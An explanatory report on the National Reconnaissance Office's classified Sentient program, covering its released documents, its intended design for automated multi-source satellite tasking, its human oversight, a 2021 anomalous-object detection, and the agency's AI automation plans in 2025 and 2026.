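# Sentient: the National Reconnaissance Office's classified program for automated satellite tasking and analysis

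## What is Sentient, and how did the public learn about it?

Sentient is a classified research and development program of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the US agency that designs, buys and operates reconnaissance satellites. It aims to combine data from many sources, find patterns and anomalies, forecast what may happen next, and direct satellites accordingly. According to a short NRO description (2019), the program is part of the agency's Advanced Systems and Technology Directorate, which develops new technology. Nearly everything the public knows about Sentient comes from redacted papers that the NRO released in 2019 and 2022, a few remarks by officials, and one long magazine article.

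The NRO collects intelligence and mostly leaves its interpretation to others. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Roger Mason*, a questionnaire for a nominee to lead the agency, describes the NRO as a joint effort of the Defense Department and the intelligence community to develop, launch and operate satellites so that its "mission partners" can produce intelligence. Its main partner for pictures is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery and other data tied to a place and a time. Sentient would change this division of labor by having an NRO program take over some of the sifting that analysts at the NGA and elsewhere do by hand.

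In intelligence work, "tasking" means telling a satellite what to observe and when. Suppose a military staff wants to know whether a port is loading tanks onto ships. Someone files a request, and a satellite receives the order to photograph the port (tasking). The satellite takes the picture (collection), computers on the ground turn the raw signal into a usable image (processing), an analyst counts the tanks (exploitation), and a report goes to the staff that asked (dissemination). The agencies abbreviate this sequence as TCPED. If the count raises a new question, someone has to file a new request. In talking points prepared for its officials, the NRO (2016) describes Sentient as an attempt to turn this sequential cycle into "a learning and adaptive cycle."

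Part of that attempt is "tipping and cueing", which means using a detection by one source (the tip) to direct another sensor to the same place (the cue). In *Meet the US's spy system of the future — it's Sentient*, an article for the technology site The Verge, Sarah Scoles (2019) explains the practice with a commercial case. On 13 June 2019, someone attacked two oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. The ships' drifting beacons and local news reports suggested trouble, so analysts at the satellite company BlackSky turned their attention to the shipping lane, and the company's satellites photographed it while smoke was still rising. People connected the tip to the cue in that case, but Sentient is supposed to do so automatically and across several kinds of intelligence at once, such as imagery and intercepted signals, a combination the agencies call multi-INT.

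### Passing mentions, 2010–2017

The public learned the name Sentient well before any explanation of it appeared. Scoles reports that in October 2010 the NRO posted a request for "Sentient Enterprise" white papers (short technical proposals). The topics included "self-awareness," which was probably less exotic than it sounds. The NRO's later *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019) describes a self-aware system as one that tracks which assets are available and how well they are performing.

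Little more became public for several years. In a 2015 interview with *Signal* magazine, NRO director Betty Sapp raised the idea of a Future Ground Architecture, a new ground system to control the agency's satellites and to receive and distribute their data. EOmag, a publication on Earth observation, later reported that the NRO had tried out some of the ideas behind it in a "Sentient Enterprise Program." EOmag described Sentient as a place to test ideas and the Future Ground Architecture as the larger system the agency meant to build, though some accounts confuse the two.

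The next disclosure came on 15 March 2016, at a hearing of the House Armed Services Committee's strategic forces subcommittee. The printed record of the hearing is *Fiscal Year 2017 Budget Request for National Security Space* (2017). In testimony quoted by EOmag, Frank Calvelli, the NRO's second-in-command, wrote that the Future Ground Architecture would create "an integrated enterprise" serving users of all types. Scoles writes that the hearing included a quick summary of Sentient and that the program had not been mentioned in public meetings since.

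That is not quite right if she means meetings of every kind. Two months after the hearing, Sapp gave a speech at GEOINT, the geospatial intelligence trade's annual conference. *NRO Confirms SpaceX Launch Buy* (Breaking Defense, 2016) reported that Sapp talked about prototypes of a new ground system and "appeared to identify" one of them as Sentient. The outlet then asked the NRO's press office for details and got none.

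In March 2017 Robert Cardillo, then director of the NGA, described Sentient in a column for The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, as a system that interprets incoming data in context and automatically determines what to collect next. On 19 May, Cardillo and Sapp testified together before the same House subcommittee. The House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2018 Priorities and Posture of the National Security Space Enterprise* (2017) records their spoken testimony. Sapp's opening remarks described the NRO's responsibilities, from research to operations, without naming Sentient.

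Cardillo's written statement for the day does not name Sentient either, though a reader who already knows about the program will notice similarities. Cardillo (2017), in *Fiscal Year 2018 Priorities and Posture of the National Security Space Enterprise*, writes of using the NRO's satellites through "dynamic, model-driven collection" and predicts that technology could automate 75 percent or more of the rote work that his staff did manually. That percentage is a forecast about the NGA's workload, not a measure of anything Sentient has done.

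Sapp's longer prepared statement begins on page 63 of the printed record, but the plain-text edition omits it. A better source for the description of Sentient as a "thinking system" is therefore a 2019 email to Scoles in which Karen Furgerson, deputy director of the NRO's public affairs office, used those words. Furgerson also said that the public record is thin because the program is classified and the NRO "rarely appears before Congress in open hearings." Even the open hearing of May 2017 lasted little more than an hour before the members moved to a closed session.

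### The documents of February 2019

The first substantial documents on Sentient became public because a journalist requested them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request US government records. The NRO's *Freedom of Information Act Public Request Log* (2018) lists a request, case F-2018-00108, for all documents on the program's outline, mission statement, objectives and achievements. The log puts case numbers, requesters and dates in separate columns, and matching them in order suggests that Sarah Scoles filed the request on 18 June 2018.

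The NRO approved the Sentient papers for release eight months later, on 19 and 21 February 2019. Seven of them total 23 pages, almost half of them in the NRO's communications plan (2019) for the program. The other six are the white paper; the talking points; the short description; the NRO's two-page program summary, *Sentient Program* (2019); the NRO's memo *SENTIENT Challenge Themes* (2019); and the NRO's "Sentient Initiative" (2019), a one-page statement of a few sentences.

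| Document | Pages | Highest visible marking | When written | What the NRO removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper | 2 | None | Undated | Part of the background section and of several bullet points |
| Talking points | 1 | Mostly paragraphs marked unclassified | September 2016 | Part of the opening definition |
| Program summary | 2 | Secret, Talent Keyhole | Perhaps January 2017 | Scattered passages |
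| Short description | 2 | Secret, Special Intelligence, Talent Keyhole | Undated | Scattered wording |
| Communications plan | 11 | Secret, Talent Keyhole | December 2015 or later | The list of stakeholders, several goals and one entire page |
| "Challenge Themes" memo | 4 | None | Undated | A few words on the first page and the signature |
| "Sentient Initiative" statement | 1 | None | Undated | Nothing visible |

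Secret is the middle of the three US classification levels. The marking "Talent Keyhole" further restricts a document to people cleared for material from reconnaissance satellites, and "Special Intelligence" restricts it to people cleared for material from intercepted communications. Several of the papers also carry a marking that allows the NRO to share them with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Scoles writes that many of the released documents were formerly secret or top secret. None of these seven shows a marking above Secret. A code beside each deletion identifies the FOIA exemption that the NRO invoked.

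The deletions are very uneven. The "Challenge Themes" memo is the longest continuous text in the group, and two of its four pages have no deletions. The communications plan lists at least eleven numbered goals, of which seven are readable, and its page 8 is blank except for the release stamps.

This evidence is mostly the program's own account of itself, written for people whose support it wanted. The communications plan lists Congress, the White House budget office, the military commands and the other large intelligence agencies among its audiences. It proposes "marketing materials," and its first goal is to "sustain the positive perception of the Sentient Program" among congressional leaders and their staff. It also records that Congress was asking how the NRO was developing Sentient further and building it into its systems for managing collection. The program summary reads like a brochure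 for analysts and offers training and briefings on request.

Such papers are good evidence of what the NRO wanted Sentient to be, but weak evidence of how well it performed. The readable text contains no test results, error rates or comparison with ordinary tasking. The memo's figures describe the problem Sentient was meant to address. It says that only about 55 percent of analysts report into the main shared database, and that analysts spend nearly 65 percent of their time wrestling with data. It does not explain where either figure comes from.

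The white paper describes a "Sentient vision" in which automated, multi-INT collection would extend across all the intelligence community's systems. The directorate was actually paying for an environment to demonstrate the technologies that such a vision would ultimately need. This distinction bears on almost every later claim about the program. The "Sentient Initiative" statement is more direct, calling the whole thing "an experiment and developmental effort." Present-tense sentences in the other papers, such as the claim in the talking points that Sentient "substantially improves" the value of the NRO's satellites, fit poorly with that description.

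The documents' dates are also easy to misread, since 2019 is when they were released, not when they were written. The most misleading date is 13 February 2012, at the bottom of the program summary. That line begins with "DRV FM," for "derived from," and gives the date of the classification guide that the author consulted when marking the page. It therefore doesn't show that the NRO was describing a fairly complete Sentient that early. The talking points are headed September 2016 but also have a stray "2012" at the bottom, probably left over from the same citation.

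The line above holds a better clue, a declassification date of 12 January 2067 with the code 25X1. That code exempts a document from the automatic declassification that US rules otherwise require after 25 years. Officials who use the exemption commonly set the new date fifty years from the day of writing, so the summary may have been written on 12 January 2017. But its author could have copied the line from an older file or counted from some other date.

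The remaining papers are even harder to date. The communications plan mentions a December 2015 revision of its briefing materials, so it is unlikely to be much older than that. The memo cites an Ebola outbreak in Africa as an example of a big-data problem, which may be a reference to the West African epidemic that began in 2014.

### The article of July 2019

The Verge published Scoles's article on 31 July 2019. It opens at a conference in Colorado that spring, where someone in the audience asked when the Defense Department would have a real-time, automated picture of the world's military forces. Chirag Parikh, an NGA official, replied that there were "a lot of really good classified answers," then added, "If not now, very soon." Parikh didn't name a program, but Scoles connected his reply with Sentient.

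Scoles's article included an official's on-the-record answers, which the released papers could not supply. Furgerson confirmed in outline what Sentient does and said it was still under development, but declined to comment on the program's early timing. Scoles also interviewed people outside the program, including Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, and Allen Thomson, a retired CIA analyst. Their remarks are informed guesses. Thomson says the data Sentient is meant to take in is "everything," but he prefaces this with "as I understand it" and calls it aspirational.

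Much of the rest of the article is about BlackSky, a company whose system Scoles calls "essentially Sentient's unclassified doppelgänger." BlackSky was willing to talk, so most of the article's concrete details are about the company, including the figures of 25 satellites, more than 40,000 news sources, and 100 million mobile devices. These figures don't directly describe Sentient, and the NRO gave Scoles no specific answer about whether Sentient uses commercial data.

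Within days, other outlets had picked up the story, and some exaggerated it. Silicon Republic's *US military actually called its 'artificial brain' experiment Sentient* (2019) said that The Verge had "uncovered classified documents," but the NRO had reviewed, redacted and released them itself. Futurism's *The Military Secretly Built An "Artificial Brain" Called Sentient* said that the system can "direct military operations." The closest statement in the program summary is a much smaller claim about integrating sensors "to support tactical operations." Both headlines use the phrase "artificial brain," which Scoles had also used in her own voice but which appears nowhere in the readable text of the seven documents.

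The NRO released further records that mention Sentient in 2022, as The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified government files, later reported.

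## How is Sentient meant to work?

The NRO's plans for Sentient start from the problem that analysts have too much data. In the "Challenge Themes" memo, the NRO writes that analysts used to look for a needle in a haystack and now face "almost an infinite number of haystacks." Social media, high-definition video and newer kinds of sensors add data faster than the average analyst can read it.

According to the memo, American intelligence agencies track about 750,000 "reportable entities," each with a baseline, or record of its usual state. Most are fixed facilities and similar targets. The database lacks good ways to flag activity or model movement, so it presumably works better for missile factories than for missile trucks.

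Besides losing most of their working time to struggling with data, many analysts don't file their reports in the main database. The memo's author blames this on deadlines and old systems. An analyst with a customer waiting writes a one-off report in whatever form works, but it doesn't fit the database, so the next analyst can't find it. A machine that learned what is normal from this database would have the same gaps. The author also complains that the agencies miss chances to observe things because they can't connect what they already know in time to act on it.

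The agencies had hoped to adopt a method from astronomy. Machines would report automatically on 99 percent of what the sensors collected, and analysts would look at the remaining 1 percent, mostly items the software had flagged. According to the memo, this approach "has not come to fruition." The overload persisted in 2026, when AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, quoted William Adkins, the NRO's second-in-command, as saying that "the haystacks are getting bigger."

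Even a working pipeline of that kind would catch only what someone had thought to look for. Analysts can write a template for a familiar event's appearance and have software search for matches. The memo describes a harder challenge in the "unknown unknowns," meaning behavior for which nobody has written a template. The plan was to have machines test alternative hypotheses, a kind of automated "red teaming" (deliberately challenging the accepted view), and pick out behavior that fits none of them.

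Suppose trucks gather at a remote site. Software could compare the scene with what it would expect from construction, a military exercise or a harvest, and flag the site if none of them fits well. But it might flag flood relief for the same reason, so someone would still have to work out whether the activity matters. The memo doesn't explain how the machines would form hypotheses or how many false leads the NRO would tolerate.

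### Principles and components

In the white paper, the NRO sets out three principles for Sentient. One is "problem-centric intelligence", which means starting from a question rather than a request for a picture. For example, a military staff worried about tanks at a port would register the question of whether an army is preparing to ship them, instead of ordering a photograph of the port. The system would then work out which observations could help answer the question.

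"Multi-INT end-to-end" means combining different kinds of intelligence at every stage, from choosing what to collect to writing the final report. The last principle, "trusted machine automation," follows from the volume of data, which the white paper treats as too large to handle any other way. The readable text doesn't explain what would make people trust the automation. The NRO's communications plan lists greater confidence among analysts as a goal, so the agency evidently did not take their trust for granted.

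The NRO's talking points of September 2016 divide Sentient's work into four core functions, each with a guiding question. The program summary has its own list of components. The two lists overlap but don't match exactly, and the pairing below is an interpretation based on their descriptions.

| Core function in the talking points | Guiding question, paraphrased | Closest component in the program summary |
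|---|---|---|
| Data ingest and processing | What information do we have about this situation? | Informatics and processing: combining data about objects in order to identify, locate and track them |
| Sense-making | What does it mean, and what else do I need to know? | Sensemaking: understanding current activity, predicting new activity and discovering unknown activity |
| Orchestrated collection | Which coordinated collection would best fill the gaps? | Collection orchestration: choosing and coordinating what the sensors observe |
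| Framework and human/machine interface | How does the system interact with people? | No component of that name, but the summary mentions alerts, a visual display and analyst training |
| No direct counterpart | None | Problem decomposition: turning an intelligence problem into a mission thread |

The other work depends on problem decomposition, which the talking points don't list separately. According to the NRO's program summary, people break down an intelligence problem by documenting the signs that would reveal it, the sensors that might detect those signs, and strategies for targeting them. The result is a "mission thread." One goal in the communications plan is to build threads through "more rigorous problem decomposition," with several indicators supporting each hypothesis, which suggests that some earlier threads relied on less evidence.

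Informatics and processing includes what the summary appears to call "entity resolution" (part of the phrase is deleted), which means determining whether two records refer to the same thing. If a ship's radio beacon reports one position and a radar image shows an unlabeled vessel nearby, the software has to determine whether these are one ship or two. A mistake would affect every later step, since the system would be tracking a ship that doesn't exist or overlooking one that does.

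Sensemaking then compares the combined data with a catalog of normal patterns, looks for anomalies and forecasts what an adversary might do. It also identifies what else the system needs to know, which separates Sentient from an ordinary analysis tool. Collection orchestration then directs sensors to gather that information, and the new data starts the process again.

Orchestration would greatly change how the NRO runs its satellites. According to Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites* (2025), operators on the ground have historically controlled each satellite separately, with orders that agency director Christopher Scolese summed up as "satellite X, do this." Scolese wants a user to be able to ask, for example, how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait and have AI choose the sensors, angles and times. The article doesn't name Sentient, but this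 aim closely resembles the one in the program's papers from years earlier.

Such a system would do most of its processing on the ground. In the 2015 interview with AFCEA's magazine *Signal*, published as *The NRO Looks Down to Look Up*, Betty Sapp said that the NRO launches "dumb spacecraft" and relies on ground systems to make them smart. The agency had traditionally built separate ground equipment for each kind of satellite, which made the satellites hard to use together. Sapp cited Sentient as an experiment in coordinating them, with one sensor automatically cueing another at machine speed.

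The program summary also lists space protection, which covers prototypes for defending satellites and keeping them working. This work has little to do with finding missile trucks, which suggests that Sentient included related research projects as well as a single piece of software.

### Scheduled and activity-based collection

The communications plan contrasts Sentient's method, "activity-based collection," with "schedule-driven" and "standing-deck" collection. The plan doesn't define these terms, but a standing deck is essentially a list of places that satellites photograph repeatedly. A satellite might photograph an airfield every morning, whether or not anything is happening there. Under activity-based collection, it would photograph the airfield because an observation or forecast suggests that something is happening there or soon will be.

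Fixed schedules are poorly suited to moving targets. According to *Rethinking Collection Management to Better Track Mobile Targets* (2024), from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, conventional tasking splits the work among separate intelligence sources and organizes it around fixed areas. This makes it hard to keep many mobile military targets in view at once. When a truck drives out of one area, responsibility for tracking it may pass to someone else or to no one.

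Scheduled collection provides regular pictures of quiet places, which show what those places normally look like. The NRO's papers don't discuss this advantage. If satellites photographed only places where a model expected activity, the catalog of normal patterns would slowly go out of date, and there would be few chances to find what the model was missing. A sensible system would probably keep some scheduled collection for this reason, and nothing in the released text rules that out.

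According to the communications plan, the program still had to demonstrate the advantages of Sentient's approach to the rest of the intelligence community. The plan also calls for a change of "tradecraft and culture," which is understandable because an analyst who gives up a guaranteed daily picture has to trust the system to take one when it matters.

### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The NRO has not disclosed Sentient's algorithms, and the released papers don't show whether the program uses this calculation.

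An analyst wants to know whether a missile unit is leaving its base. Problem decomposition turns the question into a mission thread with two signs of departure: a burst of radio traffic from the base and launch vehicles lined up outside their shelters. The thread also names the satellites that could detect each sign and sets a rule for when to use them. Past records show the unit leaves on 2 percent of days, so the probability starts at 2 percent.

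One morning a satellite detects a burst of radio traffic. Bursts like this occur on 80 percent of the days when the unit leaves and 10 percent of the days when it stays. Over 1,000 days, the unit would leave on 20, with a burst on 16 of them. It would stay on 980, with a burst on 98. A burst therefore means a departure in 16 cases out of 114:

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 14 percent

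That is too low to justify interrupting an analyst, but it is seven times the usual figure and high enough to justify taking a picture. The radio burst is the tip, and the order sending an imaging satellite to look at the base is the cue. Before issuing the order, the software has to check that a suitable satellite will pass over in time and isn't needed for a more urgent task. The program summary mentions this check only in a phrase about basing automated collection on "feasibility."

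The image shows vehicles lined up outside. Suppose that such an image appears in 90 percent of real departures and 5 percent of false alarms. The new calculation starts from 14 percent:

(0.14 × 0.90) / (0.14 × 0.90 + 0.86 × 0.05) ≈ 75 percent

The system then sends the analyst an alert, ideally with both pieces of evidence attached. If the image had shown no vehicles, the probability would have dropped below 2 percent and no alert would have been needed.

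A satellite that photographed the base every day for 1,000 days, with the same error rates, would catch 18 of the 20 departures and produce 49 false alarms. The mission thread would need only 114 pictures and produce about 5 false alarms, but it would catch only about 14 departures. Most of the extra misses come from days when the unit leaves without a burst of radio traffic, so no satellite photographs the base. A unit that guessed the rule could avoid triggering a picture by keeping its radios quiet.

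The 75 percent figure also assumes that the two signs give false alarms for unrelated reasons. A training exercise might produce both the radio traffic and the lined-up vehicles. If vehicles appeared on 30 percent of the false-alarm days instead of 5 percent, the final probability would be about 33 percent. Adding another kind of sensor helps much less when the same harmless event can cause false alarms in both.

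### What do people do?

In a 2016 conference speech, as Breaking Defense reported it, NRO director Sapp said the agency expected to field a ground system that could direct sensors, redirect them and learn, "all before any human sees what's happening." Sentient was apparently one of the prototypes for that future system. Popular accounts often describe Sentient itself as moving satellites without human input, and official language like Sapp's encourages this.

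The program's own papers describe a larger role for people. The white paper calls for "analyst-driven machine automation to enable autonomous tasking." The talking points promise to involve analysts "throughout the cycle" while tasking, collection and processing run at machine speed. According to the program summary, a visual interface lets analysts interact with the program and understand its automated decisions. The summary also offers customers training in developing mission threads, monitoring alerts and retrieving images.

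Karen Furgerson, the NRO spokesperson, told Scoles that having "humans in the loop" to oversee the data was a key way of monitoring the algorithm's performance. The phrase suggests more control than these people may have. In debates about automation, it usually means that someone must approve an action before the machine takes it, but Furgerson's answer would also fit a person who reviews the results later and corrects the software.

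The Black Vault quotes a 2021 email as saying that Sentient had a model for finding unidentified aerial objects in imagery but needed "an external customer to ask for it to be turned on."

People help define what Sentient looks for, and they receive and review what it finds. The documents do not show whether a person approves each tasking order in between. The repeated references to machine speed make it unlikely that someone considers every order at length, but an operator could still hold a veto, or approve a mission thread once and let the software issue orders within that thread's limits. The arrangement might also differ between a demonstration and a live operation.

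### What data does Sentient use?

The released papers describe the broad types of sensors fairly clearly but are vague about nearly everything else. The program summary states that Sentient integrates "various tactical and national sensors." National sensors include the NRO's satellites, while tactical ones belong to military units and might include radars or cameras on aircraft. The white paper adds that the program should combine different physical ways of sensing and work across several security levels.

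Imagery is the best documented input. In the short description, the NRO writes about finding better ways to use its imaging satellites, and the 2021 email also refers to imagery. Intercepted signals are very likely another input, given the repeated references to multi-INT and the "Special Intelligence" marking on the short description. The readable text doesn't specify which signals.

The "Challenge Themes" memo complains that analysts lack good access, while they work, to open sources, foreign sources, sensitive law enforcement information and activity related to citizens based in the United States. This shows that someone in the program saw the gap as a problem, not that Sentient takes in this information.

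The longer lists of Sentient's possible inputs come from outsiders. Steven Aftergood told Scoles that the data "could include" intercepted international communications, earlier imagery and reports from human sources, all of which intelligence agencies ordinarily use. Allen Thomson went much further, describing the aspiration as "everything", which could include financial data, weather, shipping statistics, Google searches and records of pharmaceutical purchases. The "Challenge Themes" memo mentions Google search queries as an example of how Google tracked flu outbreaks, not as an input to Sentient.

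BlackSky gives a more concrete picture of how such a system can work, though it is commercial and Scoles described it as it stood in 2019. The company drew on satellite images, news, mobile devices, 70,000 ships and planes, eight social networks and 5,000 environmental sensors. It processed each type of data differently. Software might extract names and places from a news story, or map damaged buildings in an image taken after an earthquake. A "fusion engine" then combined the results, directed satellites and alerted analysts when events met preset criteria.

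Scoles gives the example of counting Russian fighter jets. Software trained on the outlines of particular aircraft can find them on a runway, but a count of 45 at one base and none at another means little by itself. The system also needs data on how many jets the bases usually hold and how often they fly, and perhaps on whether the local news reports anything unusual. It can then select the next place to observe. This resembles the cycle in the NRO's papers, in which a departure from a baseline leads to a new collection order.

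The similarity is weakest on the "unknown unknowns." Alerts based on preset criteria cover events someone has already imagined, and BlackSky's description doesn't explain how a machine would recognize an important event nobody had anticipated. The company's system was also new, and Scoles wrote that its usefulness was still unproven.

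## How far has Sentient got, and is there evidence that it works?

Analysts were using Sentient by about 2016, and by 2021 it was finding objects in real satellite images. The NRO has not published any measure of how well it has worked.

### From research project to prototype with users

According to Scoles, the program reached its first research and development milestone in 2013, about three years after the request for white papers. The NRO redacted what the milestone was, so it could have been anything from a successful test on old data to a live satellite responding to an automatic cue. Wikipedia's *Sentient (intelligence analysis system)* quotes Betty Sapp as saying at the GEOINT 2013 conference that Sentient "will allow NRO to be not only responsive, but also predictive."

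The NRO's communications plan, from December 2015 or later, lists "current users" and "future users" of Sentient as separate audiences. Its goals are to serve existing customers better and to tell other organizations about the program. The plan also mentions "Sentient-driven collection," so the software was presumably influencing what real sensors observed. Its schedule includes "mission success" updates, which suggests that staff were gathering examples of good results, but none of those examples is public.

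In the program summary, perhaps written in January 2017, the NRO offers analysts training in how to create a Sentient account, which suggests that Sentient was more than a laboratory demonstration. Yet in the same summary the NRO calls it an "on-going" research and development program. In the talking points of September 2016, the NRO is still "developing" the architecture, and in the undated short description it writes that Sentient "will continue to investigate" ways of alerting analysts and tasking imaging satellites. Robert Cardillo, then director of the NGA, called Sentient "a research and development effort, conducted jointly with NRO" in 2017, according to another copy of the Wikipedia article. His wording suggests that the NGA was a partner in the work as well as a customer.

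According to a 2018 presentation that Scoles mentions, Sentient would go live that year. But in 2019 the NRO told Scoles that the program was still under development. The date may have slipped, or the presentation may have been wrong. Both statements could also be true if the NRO had one version in regular use while it developed the next.

Most of this evidence is consistent with a prototype that analysts could use on real problems. The March 2026 version of the Wikipedia article dates Sentient's "core buildout" to between 2010 and 2016, but that doesn't mean the system was complete by 2016.

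### Evidence of performance

The communications plan has the most information about Sentient's performance, some of it unflattering. One goal is to raise analysts' confidence that Sentient provides "relevant, timely information when compared to standing-deck collection." Some analysts evidently still preferred standing-deck collection, which uses a fixed list of places to photograph. But people can distrust a new tool that works well, so this doesn't mean Sentient was failing.

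The NRO also wanted to connect Sentient's collection more closely with analysts' reports, so that it could assess the system's "true operational effectiveness and utility." If Sentient orders a picture of a port, for example, the NRO has to find out whether an analyst used it and whether it affected the finished report to know if it was useful. The plan implies that the NRO could not yet do this well. One reason may be that so many analysts filed their reports outside the main database, where they would have been hard to trace.

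The plan also says that "obstacles must be overcome" before the agencies can make full use of Sentient, but its readable text does not identify them.

According to Wikipedia, which cites the 2015 *Signal* interview, Sapp said the NRO had received more requests to demonstrate Sentient than "any other capability since the beginning of the organization's history," a period of more than fifty years. The requests suggest considerable interest, but they are weak evidence that Sentient works, because people usually ask for a demonstration when they don't yet know whether something works.

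Allen Thomson, a retired CIA analyst, told Scoles in 2019 that he saw no sign of large-scale success. That is a fair description of what outsiders could see, but only weak evidence of failure, because the NRO would probably keep a success secret.

A proper test would compare Sentient with scheduled collection on the same targets over the same months. It would count the important events each method caught, the false alarms each produced and the pictures each needed. The NRO may have run such a test, since the plan was to demonstrate "significant advantages" over scheduled collection, but any results are not public.

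### The Future Ground Architecture and the $238 million

Confusing Sentient with the Future Ground Architecture makes Sentient look bigger and more complete than the evidence supports. The Future Ground Architecture was the NRO's plan to connect its separate ground stations. The agency's ground sites include the Aerospace Data Facilities in Colorado, the eastern United States and the Southwest. Networked stations would make it easier to combine data from different satellites. The NRO could also give satellites already in orbit new abilities by updating its ground software.

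Sentient needs connections of this kind because it can't send an imaging satellite to follow up an intercepted signal if the systems controlling the two sensors don't communicate. But the NRO could connect all its ground stations and still have people decide what to photograph, so progress on the network isn't evidence that Sentient's forecasts or automated tasking work.

An NRO release of June 2022, quoted in Wikipedia's notes, gives the clearest official statement of the relationship. It describes Sentient as a "research and development framework that enhances the GED operational framework." GED is evidently the NRO's ground organization, so on this description it ran the working system and Sentient was a research project that added to it. The sentence may be older than the release, as with the papers of 2019.

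An older version of the Wikipedia article made another doubtful connection. It called NROL-76, a satellite that SpaceX launched for the NRO in May 2017, "the only disclosed Sentient mission." It cited the Breaking Defense article of May 2016, which covered both the planned SpaceX launch and Sapp's remarks about ground system prototypes but doesn't show that the satellite was part of Sentient. The 2026 version omits the claim.

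There is similar confusion about the best-known figure for Sentient's budget. The 2026 version of the Wikipedia article gives Sentient's cost as $238 million a year between 2015 and 2017, while the older version gave the same amount for Sentient and the Future Ground Architecture together. Both versions cite a page on the American Nuclear Society's site about Lieutenant Colonel Thomas "Tommy" Nix, a Space Force officer. His biography also appears in ASCEND's *Tommy Nix*, a page from a space conference, and in Potomac Officers Club's *Lt Col Thomas Nix*, from a networking group for government contractors. Both pages have the same wording about the money.

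According to the biography, Nix was both technical lead for the "Multi-Int Fusion Processing System" and chief of the Sentient Operations Branch, and in that combined assignment he oversaw a budget of $238 million a year. The budget therefore covers more than Sentient, and the biography doesn't give Sentient's share.

The $238 million figure may also leave out much of Sentient's research, because Nix worked in the ground organization and, according to the NRO's white paper, the Advanced Systems and Technology Directorate was funding the program. Sentient's real budget could have been higher or lower, so the figure is not a usable estimate.

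Nix's job title indicates that Sentient had an operations branch inside the ground organization, which suggests that the NRO had begun to move some of the program from research into regular use.

### The detection of 6 May 2021

The public record contains one documented detection by Sentient. The Black Vault's *Highly Classified NRO System Detects Possible "Tic-Tac" Object in 2021* (2023) describes three sets of records that the NRO released in 2022: a 10-page file titled "Recent Sentient Highlights," a 20-page presentation about the detection and a 15-page chain of emails. The NRO withheld at least 24 pages in full when it released the first two.

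On 6 May 2021, Sentient detected an object less than 10 meters long at a location that the NRO has redacted. According to the slides, the object "did not match the visual signature of typical aircraft detections." This implies that Sentient often detected aircraft, and that the software or its operators knew what those detections normally looked like. The case resembles what the NRO promised in its earlier papers, where a machine finds something and somebody notices that it doesn't fit the usual pattern. The slides don't make clear whether the software or a person noticed the mismatch.

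Sentient also detected a vessel about 25 kilometers from the object. The same slide refers to command-and-control activities (directing military forces) and to the possibility that the vessel was there by coincidence. So someone was trying to interpret the two detections together, though redactions hide most of the reasoning.

The slides describe the object as "likely not a sensor artifact" (a false mark produced by the camera) but recommend more detailed analysis of the imagery. They also report that the object appeared in a second image of the same area, taken about 15 seconds later. The Black Vault inferred from this that at least one other sensor had detected it.

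That doesn't follow, because one satellite can take two pictures 15 seconds apart. A second picture from the same camera would make a momentary glitch less likely, but it would do less to rule out a lasting camera fault or a repeated software error. A sighting by a separate sensor would be stronger evidence that the object was real. It might also be a sign of successful tipping and cueing, if the first detection had prompted the second sensor to look. The passages that The Black Vault quotes don't establish either point.

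They also leave open whether Sentient chose to photograph that area or searched a picture that someone had ordered for another reason. In the second case, the episode is evidence that Sentient could analyze images, but not that it could direct satellites.

A single case from slides about "highlights" also can't show how reliable the system was. In the invented missile example, a presentation could look impressive by including the departures the system caught and leaving out the ones it missed.

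The email about Sentient's model for unidentified aerial phenomena (UAP) dates from 29 June 2021, nearly eight weeks after the detection. Its subject line is "Sentient R&D support to UAPTF" (the Defense Department's UAP Task Force). The NRO redacted the names, but The Black Vault thinks the correspondents included the task force, the NRO and possibly a contractor.

The writer said that an outside customer had to ask for the model "to be turned on", which suggests that it was off at the time. If it was also off in May, Sentient found the object with its ordinary tools. Requiring an outside request fits the NRO's role of collecting intelligence for other agencies, but the readable replies do not show whether anyone made one. The email also shows that people involved with Sentient still called it research and development eight years after its first milestone.

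No later official finding on the object appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether Sentient correctly detected something unusual or raised a false alarm.

### Automated tasking in 2025 and 2026

The NRO now has a stronger reason to automate tasking than it had when Sentient began. Scolese (2026) said in *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, a speech at the GEOINT conference on 6 May, that the agency had added over 200 satellites in two years. The NRO (2026) warned in its summary of the speech that such growth will exceed what human operators can effectively manage.

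More satellites also produce more data and make coordination harder. In NRO's *Dr. Scolese speaks at AAS Goddard Space Science Symposium* (2026), the agency's director says that a capability now means a constellation working as one system. If ten satellites can photograph a port, a person or a program has to choose one and decide what the other nine should do.

The NRO already uses some AI for this work. Scolese told Breaking Defense in September 2025 that AI helps monitor the constellations and helps customers make better use of them. The agency was also testing satellites, called Big Impact, that can make some decisions in orbit. Two of them, small CubeSats launched in early 2025, tested compact optics and AI software.

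The May 2026 speech mixes tools in use with tools the NRO hopes to have. The table separates the two groups and pairs each tool with the closest part of Sentient. The pairings are an interpretation.

| Capability | Status in May 2026 | Closest part of Sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of hundreds of classes of object, built into analysts' workflows | In use | Data ingest and processing |
| Combined intelligence for troops in near real time | In use | Data ingest and processing |
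| Generative AI that summarizes large amounts of data | In use | No close counterpart |
| AI agents that coordinate actions across NRO systems and search its data | Rollout under way | Orchestrated collection |
| An interface that turns plain-language questions into system requests | Experimental | Human/machine interface |
| Software that combines reports, predicts important activity and sends alerts | Planned | Sense-making |
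| "Collection agents" that watch for gaps in knowledge and direct sensors to fill them | Planned | Orchestrated collection |

Scolese says users cannot yet ask the NRO for information in everyday words, though he also lists making tasking "conversational" among the ways the agency is applying AI. The Taiwan Strait question from his 2025 remarks was likewise an example of what he wanted users to be able to ask.

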